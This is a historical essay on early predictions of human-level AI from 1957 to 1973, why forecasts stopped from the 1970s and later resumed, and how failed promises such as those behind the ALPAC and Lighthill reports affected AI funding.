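# Why AI researchers stopped predicting human-level AI, and how the predictions came back

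## The first forecasts of human-level AI, 1957 to 1973

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can do. Nobody was close to building one when artificial intelligence became a research field in the 1950s, but several of the field's founders publicly predicted roughly when it would arrive. Most of their dates fell before the end of the century, and those dates passed without it. From the 1970s most AI researchers stopped making such forecasts, and many avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence". Forecasts came back decades later, first in surveys and trend extrapolations and then in public statements by the heads of AI laboratories.

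A timeline forecast is a prediction of when human-level AI, or something close to it, will exist, given as a date, a range of dates, or a probability by some date. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, places the peak of AI hype between 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and 1973, the year of James Lighthill's hostile report on AI research in Britain.

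The forecasts of those years are easy to misread because forecasters moved freely between narrow and general AI. A narrow system does one kind of task. A chess program that beats every living player is still narrow, since it cannot summarise a letter or plan a journey. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recognised the distinction early. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he wrote that the theorem-provers and chess programs of the day rivalled people "in restricted areas". Others would make a much larger, undated claim about general intelligence, then give a date for a narrow task in the next sentence, and later writers conflated the two.

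### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, had written some of the first AI programs with his colleague Allen Newell. In a November 1957 talk, quoted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), he said that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music in which critics found real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about computer programs.

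None of the four is human-level AI. The sentence about the human mind is, near enough, and it has no date. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant by it but hears a few decades, given the company it keeps, and that seems right: somebody who expects a machine chess champion by 1967 does not mean 2050 by "a visible future". Still, anyone who cites the 1957 talk as a forecast of human-level AI that missed its deadline has borrowed the deadline from the chess. Simon himself was unrepentant. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, cites a 1994 interview in which he held that all his predictions had come true apart from the chess one, which was off by a factor of four. (IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so the factor of four is about right. The prediction about psychology needs a more generous marker.)

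In a 1959 report, the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build a "really useful artificial brain" within a hundred years. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a date between about 1972 and 1989. He thought that once engineers had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Later writers call this an intelligence explosion.

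In 1962 Good explained why he thought the last stretch would be short. Evolution needed billions of years to produce the human baby, and only about a million of those years went into the human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to the baby would take many times more money, and getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add a small percentage to the cost. Somebody would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good put the date for all this at 1978 and the cost at about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

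In 1965 Good said only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one able to far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", was more probable than not within the twentieth century. In 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected date had moved sixteen years later in the eight years since 1962. Some of that shift may reflect a change in what he was forecasting, since he did not describe it in the same words each time. These are still the best-formed forecasts of the period, because Good said what he expected, gave a margin of error, and revised his forecasts in print.

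Marvin Minsky of MIT was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that within our lifetime machines "may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. By 1967 he had dropped the "may" and was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is 25 or 30 years, which takes the forecast to the mid-1990s. Minsky died in 2016, so the period covered by his 1961 forecast has also ended, though he had said only that machines "may" surpass us in that time.

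### What Simon claimed in 1960

Critics most often quote a sentence from Simon's 1960 paper "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", in which he tried to picture the economy of 1985. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Read alone, this is a prediction of human-level AI by 1980.

Muehlhauser thinks the sentence is much weaker in context, because Simon then describes the jobs that people would keep. They would do some kinds of manual work, drive earth-moving equipment, solve some of the problems that have no set procedure, and provide services in which face-to-face contact is essential. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it. If he expected people to keep so much work, he may not have been talking about human-level machines at all.

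Comparative advantage does not support that conclusion. Under this principle, both parties have work to do even when one is better at everything. The economist Langlois quotes Simon's own example: if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, a firm will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Simon said explicitly that predicting such machines "says nothing of how we shall use them".

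Other sentences in the same paper are stronger than the famous one. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, quotes Simon expecting, in much less than 25 years, "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". Simon expected machines to reproduce the brain's problem-solving and information-handling sooner, within a decade. But we were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", he wrote in a passage that Langlois reproduces, so he foresaw a workforce with more mahouts (elephant drivers) and wheelbarrow pushers and fewer scientists and executives.

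The strong reading of Simon's forecast therefore mostly holds. He predicted in print, with a date, that machines would be able to do whatever people do at work. He did not predict that machines would be the economical choice for every job. This matters when comparing him with modern forecasters, because surveys of experts now ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers. Simon's 1960 forecast meets the ability part of that definition but not the price part. Muehlhauser was looking for forecasts of "HLMI (or something like it)", and he could fairly doubt that Simon's forecast covered price. But the sentences Haigh quotes count against any doubt about what Simon thought the machines would be able to do.

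### The Life magazine quotation

Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast that people attribute to him. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine that November by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". It would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", and would be a genius a few months after it began to educate itself. Darrach said he checked this with other researchers, many of whom thought the timetable a little wishful and asked for 15 years.

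Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser notes that two historians of the field, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal, and that Minsky called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told McCorduck that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were switching computer systems throughout his visit. Yet Darrach's article opens with him hurrying down a corridor behind the robot, which is moving at about four miles an hour and looking for a block to push off a platform.

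One of these two men is wrong about a matter of fact, and Darrach's record on simple facts is poor. He misspells Shakey's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He also writes that the robot, with the right devices and some basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months, gathering rocks and laying plank bridges over crevices, though according to Crevier it could barely navigate straight corridors.

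There is reason to doubt part of Minsky's own account. He later said that in those days he had shared the "realism" of John McCarthy, founder of the Stanford AI project, who used to say that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky repeating that line is from 1981, and in 1967 Minsky had written of a single generation. He was probably more optimistic in 1970 than he remembered, but less optimistic than the *Life* quotation suggests. That quotation should not count as a forecast. Excluding it matters little, because Minsky wrote and published the 1967 sentence himself.

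### How many people believed it

Not everyone who worked with computers shared the expectations of Simon, Good and Minsky. Licklider, for example, reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He allowed five years for developing close cooperation between people and computers and 15 for using it, then added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no opinion on how fast the field would reach human-level machines, and the doubters may simply have had less reason to write.

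Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, was even less optimistic. He told a panel in 1961 that computers could in principle imitate the brain, but only if somebody could describe the brain exactly and in full detail, which nobody could. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if the question ever came up. At the 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs called these "nice bets" and asked whether he would live long enough to see them settled. McCarthy also tried to persuade Pierce, without success. When computer scientists were finally polled about human-level AI in 1972, their answers varied widely.

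### Why the founders expected quick success

The optimists had reasons that were respectable at the time. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Newell and Simon had concluded by 1955 that the strings of bits inside a computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world. Symbolic AI, which programs reasoning as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, started from this idea. If thinking is symbol manipulation and a computer can manipulate any symbols, then researchers only have to find the rules.

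Researchers soon wrote programs that could prove theorems, solve puzzles and play checkers. The Logic Theorist, by Newell, Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, an early-twentieth-century treatise on logic. It worked by trial and error, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to reduce the number of possibilities it had to try. Two years later the same team built the General Problem Solver, which worked on a puzzle by choosing steps that brought it closer to the goal and setting smaller goals along the way. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion.

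The book chapter *Allen Newell* traces the belief that reasoning is "the glory of human intelligence" back to Aristotle. To people who shared this belief, machines had begun with the hardest part of intelligence. It seemed that psychology would explain how people actually think within a few years. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power they still lacked. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later claimed that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and that this goal was plausible at the time.

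Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the young researchers of the 1950s and 60s thought great chess playing contained the core of human intellectual behaviour. The researchers believed that principles found in chess, where the rules are clear and the results easy to score, would carry over to everything else. (Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that plenty of brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and that plenty of brilliant people play mediocre chess.) To anyone who held this view, a ten-year forecast for chess was close to a ten-year forecast for thinking, which partly excuses the later writers who gave Simon's undated sentence a deadline.

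### Dreyfus and the reply

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the extrapolation. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US Air Force, and through him RAND hired Hubert as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI work there (Brey, 2001). Hubert gave his evaluation in a 1965 report whose title compares AI to alchemy.

Much of Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" reviews progress toward Simon's predictions, two years before they fell due. In every area he examined, Dreyfus found early, dramatic success followed by sudden difficulty. In chess, a program at Los Alamos played a poor but legal game on a reduced board in 1956. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced their own program in 1958, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus wrote that after nine years of effort, the only improvement seemed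 to be that machines now played badly on a full-sized board.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a computer's new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, which the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had supposedly missed. Dreyfus found the proof attributed to Pappus, around the year 300. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the program, had said in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but the three years passed without machines doing so.

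Dreyfus used machine translation, on which five government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years, as his model case. He quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher in the field, who admitted that his colleagues had solved a great many problems in the first year and so thought a working system was close. The problems they had solved were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Researchers solve the easy cases first, so their early rate of success is a poor guide to the later rate, and forecasts made by "moderate extrapolation" from it will nearly always be too early.

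In the other half of the report, which is theoretical, Dreyfus argued that programs lacked three human ways of handling information. People keep much of a situation at the edge of awareness, which he called fringe consciousness, while a program has to search through it piece by piece. They can tell what is essential from what is accidental without the trial and error that a program uses. They also tolerate ambiguity, so they don't have to list the possible meanings as a program must. Dreyfus concluded that two of four types of intelligent activity don't require these abilities and could be programmed, but that the other two had to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the only prototype was the brain. As Muehlhauser points out, Dreyfus used the term "digital computer" loosely. He often wrote as if no such machine could ever do these things, but his arguments were about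 machines running the kind of program that people wrote at the time.

According to Brey, Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's report. The longest reply came from Minsky's MIT colleague Seymour Papert. In his memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), Papert called the discussion irresponsible and its facts "almost always wrong". He said that Dreyfus knew only the old papers that had reached the anthologies, and that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while the report was in press. He argued that amateurs mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one, and compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes but the engineers of supersonic airliners work on special problems and could not build an aeroplane alone. He also thought one could more easily accuse Simon of *under*-estimating in public what he and robotics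 might achieve.

The last of these is very hard to reconcile with the talk of 1957 or the paper of 1960. The chess victory embarrassed Dreyfus but did not vindicate Simon, who had predicted a computer world champion by November 1967, two months before the date on Papert's memo. But Papert also objected that Dreyfus never considered the size of computers, and that objection has held up well. He complained that Dreyfus's theory had no room for any number between "twenty" and "enormous". Even if the small machines of the first decade did fail because the tasks were beyond them, that left open what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do.

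The question weakens the forecasters' case as much as Dreyfus's. If success needed machines a million times more powerful, a ten-year forecast made in 1957 could not have come true. Minsky had said in 1961 that he doubted an IBM 704 with a larger memory might be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, but could not rule it out. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704.

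Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers but changed his mind on reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, which he judges largely correct about the methods of the 1960s and "for roughly the right reasons". A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, a LessWrong post about Dreyfus, agrees that he was mostly right in 1965 but finds little to learn from him because his answer is always no. That may be a fair complaint about his whole career, but the 1965 report also explains where the programs were stuck and why. Newell ended up working on much the same problems. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), after the first burst of programs he turned more and more to the limitations and inflexibilities that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind, and he was still working on these in 1990.

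## When the forecasts stopped

One collection of old forecasts of human-level AI contains almost none from the 1970s and 1980s, and more than half of its entries date from 2000 or later. This is close to the reverse of what one would expect if AI researchers had gone quiet on the subject in the 1990s, as people often say they did.

### The Armstrong and Sotala database

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, the oldest from the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with abilities comparable to a person's.

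To compare the forecasts, Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, which he called its "median" date. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's answer. Some people had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one. He didn't adjust those dates, because both kinds were rare and about equally common. Phrases like "during this century" required judgement because they could mean a range or a deadline. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong put the list online and invited readers to work out their own medians. One entry was his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert prediction and no longer stood by.

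The rule works well for a forecaster like Good, whose "1994, give or take ten years" becomes 1994. It works much less well for John McCarthy, who said in a 1977 article that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint of his range is 2229, and you can't infer from it what he expected.

Gaps of fifty years were common among the 95 forecasts, and seven gave dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular ideas about how people choose such dates. One is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts. They rejected the law because only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

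The other idea is that forecasters always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. A forecaster who says 20 years gets credit for working on something that will matter soon, and will probably have finished their career before anyone can check. This idea fit the data better than the first. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. They called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference for that range. They were more troubled by how similar the two groups' forecasts were, and concluded that nobody seemed to have any expertise in AI timelines.

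### The misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had columns for how each forecaster had reached a date, and one of these, "expert authority", marked exactly 62 entries. That label covered experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons, and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a model or an argument was therefore counted as a "non-expert".

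Five people, including Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while the AI theorist Marcus Hutter did not. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error and said it came from a misunderstanding between the co-authors about what the data meant. He pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and his co-authors had made the data public.

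Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. One group was researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label that some researchers took up in the 2000s for AI with broad rather than specialised ability. In this group, 54% of forecasts were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everybody else. The last group was also the most pessimistic, with half of its forecasts more than 75 years ahead. The data are very sparse, as Armstrong said, but they suggest that people already committed to general AI were the most likely to predict it in about 20 years.

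### What AI Impacts found

Grace worked at AI Impacts, a research project that studies when human-level AI might arrive and what it would do. The project's cleaned version of the collection, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has 65 forecasts. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as single forecasts, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not really about general AI. It also added a few forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed.

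AI Impacts dropped Armstrong's medians too, and recorded up to two dates for each forecast. The first was the latest year in which, going by the forecaster's words, human-level AI would still be less likely than not. The second was the earliest year in which it would be more likely than not. The median was 2033 for the first date and 2037 for the second, a little later than the 2030 that Armstrong's method gives. Forecasters' ages had almost no correlation (-0.017) with the number of years they expected to wait, which is further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law.

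Forecasts made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI about equally far in the future. The exception was six forecasts from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had thought alike, the chance of this would be 1.6%, the same as the chance of flipping six heads in a row.

In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts also rejected an argument that Armstrong and Sotala had based on failed forecasts. It objected that failed forecasts are a skewed sample, because forecasts of a short wait fail first. Armstrong and Sotala had found 15 forecasts whose dates had passed, mostly from before the AI winter (a period of reduced funding and interest) of the eighties and nineties. Their waiting times were spread much like those of the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasts probably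 suffered from the same errors.

Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people forecast AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2011, three batches of ten-year forecasts, two of twenty-year forecasts and one of thirty-year forecasts have failed. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter timelines on average than the whole collection. If the timelines look the same, the newer forecasts must differ in some way. But when AI Impacts directly compared forecasts from before and after 2000, it found no gap that chance couldn't easily explain. With only 15 failures, I would not expect either comparison to settle much.

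### Three forecasts in 22 years

Muehlhauser went through the 65 forecasts and found only three from 1971 through 1992, or about one every seven years. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power.

The earliest AI scientists made only five forecasts before 1971, or about one every four years counting from 1950. The drop to three between 1971 and 1992 is weak evidence that forecasting stopped. If AI scientists had published forecasts at a steady rate from 1950 to 1992, there would still be about a one in three chance of a split at least this weighted toward the earlier years.

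Better evidence is that Simon, Minsky and Good, who had all published expectations about general machine intelligence by 1970, have no entries in the next 22 years. The AI industry boomed during that period, growing from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. Researchers had customers, investors and reporters to impress, but they still didn't publish dates for human-level AI. Even a 1982 article in *Fortune* that opened with the question of whether the field was on the threshold of a breakthrough ended with the warning that computer "thought" was many years from rising "above the idiot level".

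The histories that Muehlhauser read give different dates for the start of the field's first bad years, but all seem to agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was. Daniel Crevier writes that older researchers gradually realised during that decade that their schedule had been "way ahead of reality". Danny Hillis remembered MIT's AI laboratory as growing explosively when he visited as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations, and the new methods didn't seem to work on larger problems.

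### Who made the other forecasts

Muehlhauser sorted the collection into four groups. Five forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where people discussed transhumanism and the technological singularity. Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, collected 23 more in 2011 and 2012 by interviewing people including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

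Muehlhauser says the collection has 65 forecasts, but the counts he gives for each group add up to 75. He gives the number of remaining forecasts as 29, which should probably be 19. That would fit his statement that the three named groups make up about 70% of the collection, since their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75.

Either way, the collection reflects a few social circles more than AI research. Wang and Potter were working for MIRI, which created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. A search by people who knew the machine learning community might have produced a rather different list. Muehlhauser found several qualifying forecasts that weren't in the collection. Much of it relies on secondary sources, and he often found that such sources did not match the originals. He had no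 reason to disparage the collection, since Armstrong thanks him and the Singularity Institute for commissioning it.

The collection is also small. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, though that count includes surveys. A forecast from 1979 could easily be missing because nobody looked for it. But if researchers had kept naming dates until the 1990s, the collection would have to be missing many forecasts, mainly from the 1970s and 1980s.

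### The 1972 survey

The one good check on what researchers thought as public forecasts were becoming rare is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who led the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, published the poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), though it is unclear whether he ran it. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) printed the results in a more readable table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*.

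Of those who answered the question of when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

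Most of the respondents thought human-level AI was decades away. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that their median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where thirty to forty was typical. She counts 63 respondents and apparently only five possible answers, with nothing between twenty years and fifty, so anyone who thought 35 would have had to choose one of those two. When she wrote, almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty years ran out in 2022, so that is now true only of the 42% who chose a longer wait.

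All six public forecasts from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The gap between these forecasts and the poll looks like a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people who speak publicly hold different views from those who don't. AI Impacts found a milder version in recent data, where surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. The median date was 2062 for AI researchers in Kruel's interviews and 2051 for those in the collection.

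In June 1972, ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the dangers of machines with human-comparable intelligence. Powell (2023), in *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, finds that the attendees predicted risks but put off acting on them indefinitely, on the grounds that it was "too early". So researchers were still willing to discuss human-level AI with each other, and to estimate when it would arrive if a pollster asked.

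After that, the polling stopped too. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey of timelines until 2005, a gap of 33 years. By June 2022 there were 19 known surveys, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, so nearly all of them date from 2005 or later.

### What changed in the 1970s and the 1990s

Most early AI papers gave no date for human-level AI, so the field as a whole never had a habit of forecasting it. In the 1970s, the few famous founders who had published dates stopped adding new ones, and hardly anyone took their place. Their colleagues' expectations may have changed much less. In 1972, the typical survey answer was that human-level AI was fifty years away. Surveys after 2005 mostly gave twenty to forty years, and nobody has survey data for the years between.

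In the 1990s people started predicting dates for human-level AI again, but they were mainly futurists. AI Impacts classifies 18 forecasters from before 2000, including eight futurists and seven AI researchers, with the AI researchers concentrated very early. From 2000 on it lists 16 AI researchers and 13 AGI researchers, but many of the forecasts from those years were answers to questions in Kruel's interviews. The 1990s therefore seem too late a date for the start of the silence. Mainstream researchers had already been quiet for about twenty years, and their silence probably became easier to notice once other people were naming dates again.

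## How failed promises cost the field money and standing

Funders cut AI budgets several times between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s. The usual explanation for why AI researchers stopped predicting human-level AI is that they had promised too much and funders punished them for it with these cuts. But many of the broken promises were about translation software or business products rather than human-level AI, and some of the cuts would probably have come whatever researchers had promised.

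AI was unusually vulnerable to losing a sponsor's confidence because it had so few sponsors. Early researchers worked mostly in a handful of laboratories, needed large, expensive computers, and produced hardly anything a company could sell. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded research for the Pentagon, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. It held no formal competitions for the money and demanded no specific results. Licklider ran the ARPA office that funded computing research, gave MIT large sums, went back to MIT to run an ARPA-funded project, and then returned to ARPA for a second term. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the field's health depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near.

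### ALPAC and machine translation

In 1963, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice on machine translation research, which they had funded for about ten years. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, the sceptic from the 1961 panel.

In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC accepted two reasons for funding machine translation research. The research might be good science with some broad relevance to the agency paying for it, or it might soon save money or meet a practical need. The agencies had mostly wanted the practical benefits, so the committee studied translation as a whole, including the work done by people.

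Even a working translation machine would have had cheap competition. The ALPAC report found that about 500 translators were registered as looking for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Three quarters of the physics papers in one sample were already in English, and several studies indicated that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

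The committee reported that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". It used "machine translation" to mean a useful text produced without a human translator or editor.

Haigh writes that American funding dried up after the ALPAC report. Nelson (1967), covering the findings for *Science*, knew of only a small number of American institutions with translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. But Nelson's article also suggests that enthusiasm was already fading before the report could have had much effect. Pangeanic's company blog post *ALPAC report* calls the report's impact exaggerated because some projects continued, notably at Wayne State University.

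According to Hutchins (1996), most of the funded research on language processing at the time was aimed at full-scale machine translation, so a cut to translation threatened nearly all the rest of that research. In July 1966 the chairman of another academy committee forwarded a statement from Pierce, because people on the committee's own side feared that funders who read the report in isolation would stop supporting computational linguistics too. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centres. He said the centres had to be large because small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". A year earlier, Dreyfus had similarly complained that people judged a field by its first easy successes.

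ALPAC is a fairly clear case of a broken promise that led to a funding cut. But the promise was to produce usable translations for government offices, and the committee did not need to consider whether machines would ever think.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's leading AI laboratory was Michie's at Edinburgh, set up with the help of a large grant from the Science Research Council (SRC). According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), by the early 1970s the council was concerned that British AI was not delivering the promised results. Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, were also pressing for expensive American computers.

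Members of the Edinburgh department were also quarrelling. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had moved there in 1967 with the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, left in 1970, and nobody wanted to take over his administrative work. Researchers competed for time on the computers. The university considered moving Longuet-Higgins and his group into a separate department.

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids. The council wanted help deciding which requests for AI money to support. McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field, and that he listed many people whose work he had consulted but no specific papers. Lighthill later charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day. The council published his survey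 with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to do a practical job, such as reading print or translating. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system. Category B came between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Its machines mimicked human abilities such as hand-eye coordination and common-sense problem solving, usually in a toy world of coloured blocks or a board game, without doing anything useful. He thought automation belonged with computer science and control engineering, and brain modelling with biology and psychology. Unless robot-building could connect the two, he saw no reason to treat AI as one field.

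Lighthill found some respectable work in automation and brain modelling, but he thought that researchers had underestimated the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine a set of items grows far faster than the set itself. Ten items can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. A program that searches through combinations may do well with a few facts and fail with a few more, and a faster computer hardly helps. Programs avoided this problem only when programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about one kind of task, which was awkward for anyone who had promised general methods. Lighthill's favourite example was Dendral, which worked out chemical structures from measurements of molecular fragments.

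He also compared AI with what conventional engineering had achieved in the same years. Smith's Aviation had built an automatic landing system and convinced regulators that it would fail less than once in ten million times. Meanwhile, he wrote, the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted".

Forecasts of human-level AI were part of Lighthill's case. He reported that most researchers were disappointed by the previous 25 years. Inflated public predictions had gone beyond what most of them expected, he wrote, and the failure of those predictions had added to their embarrassment. This agrees with the 1972 poll. Yet "able and respected scientists" had just written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He did not name them. Good had made similar forecasts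 and is on Lighthill's list of people consulted, but so are fifty others. Since people were still making such predictions, Lighthill thought it wise to check how the old ones had turned out.

He argued less carefully elsewhere. He speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. His evidence was that robots play with bricks and look at picture books.

### What the council wanted

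The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers and found that the review was less independent than it looked, because the SRC had given Lighthill a "preliminary steer" (*What is science for?*, 2020). Agar also argues that Lighthill judged AI by his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to solving practical problems. Robot-building would have done badly by that standard even if nobody had made predictions about it.

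Lighthill probably took his picture of the field from Michie himself. In a 1964 study of computing research for the council, Michie drew the field as a dumbbell, with advanced automation at one end, computer studies of the nervous system at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar thinks the two pictures are too alike to be a coincidence.

Haigh goes further than Agar's summary, stating that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Evidence that the council steered Lighthill is not enough to show this. But the council clearly had doubts before Lighthill started reading, and the quarrels at Edinburgh and the cost of the computers gave it reasons for doubt that were unrelated to forecasts.

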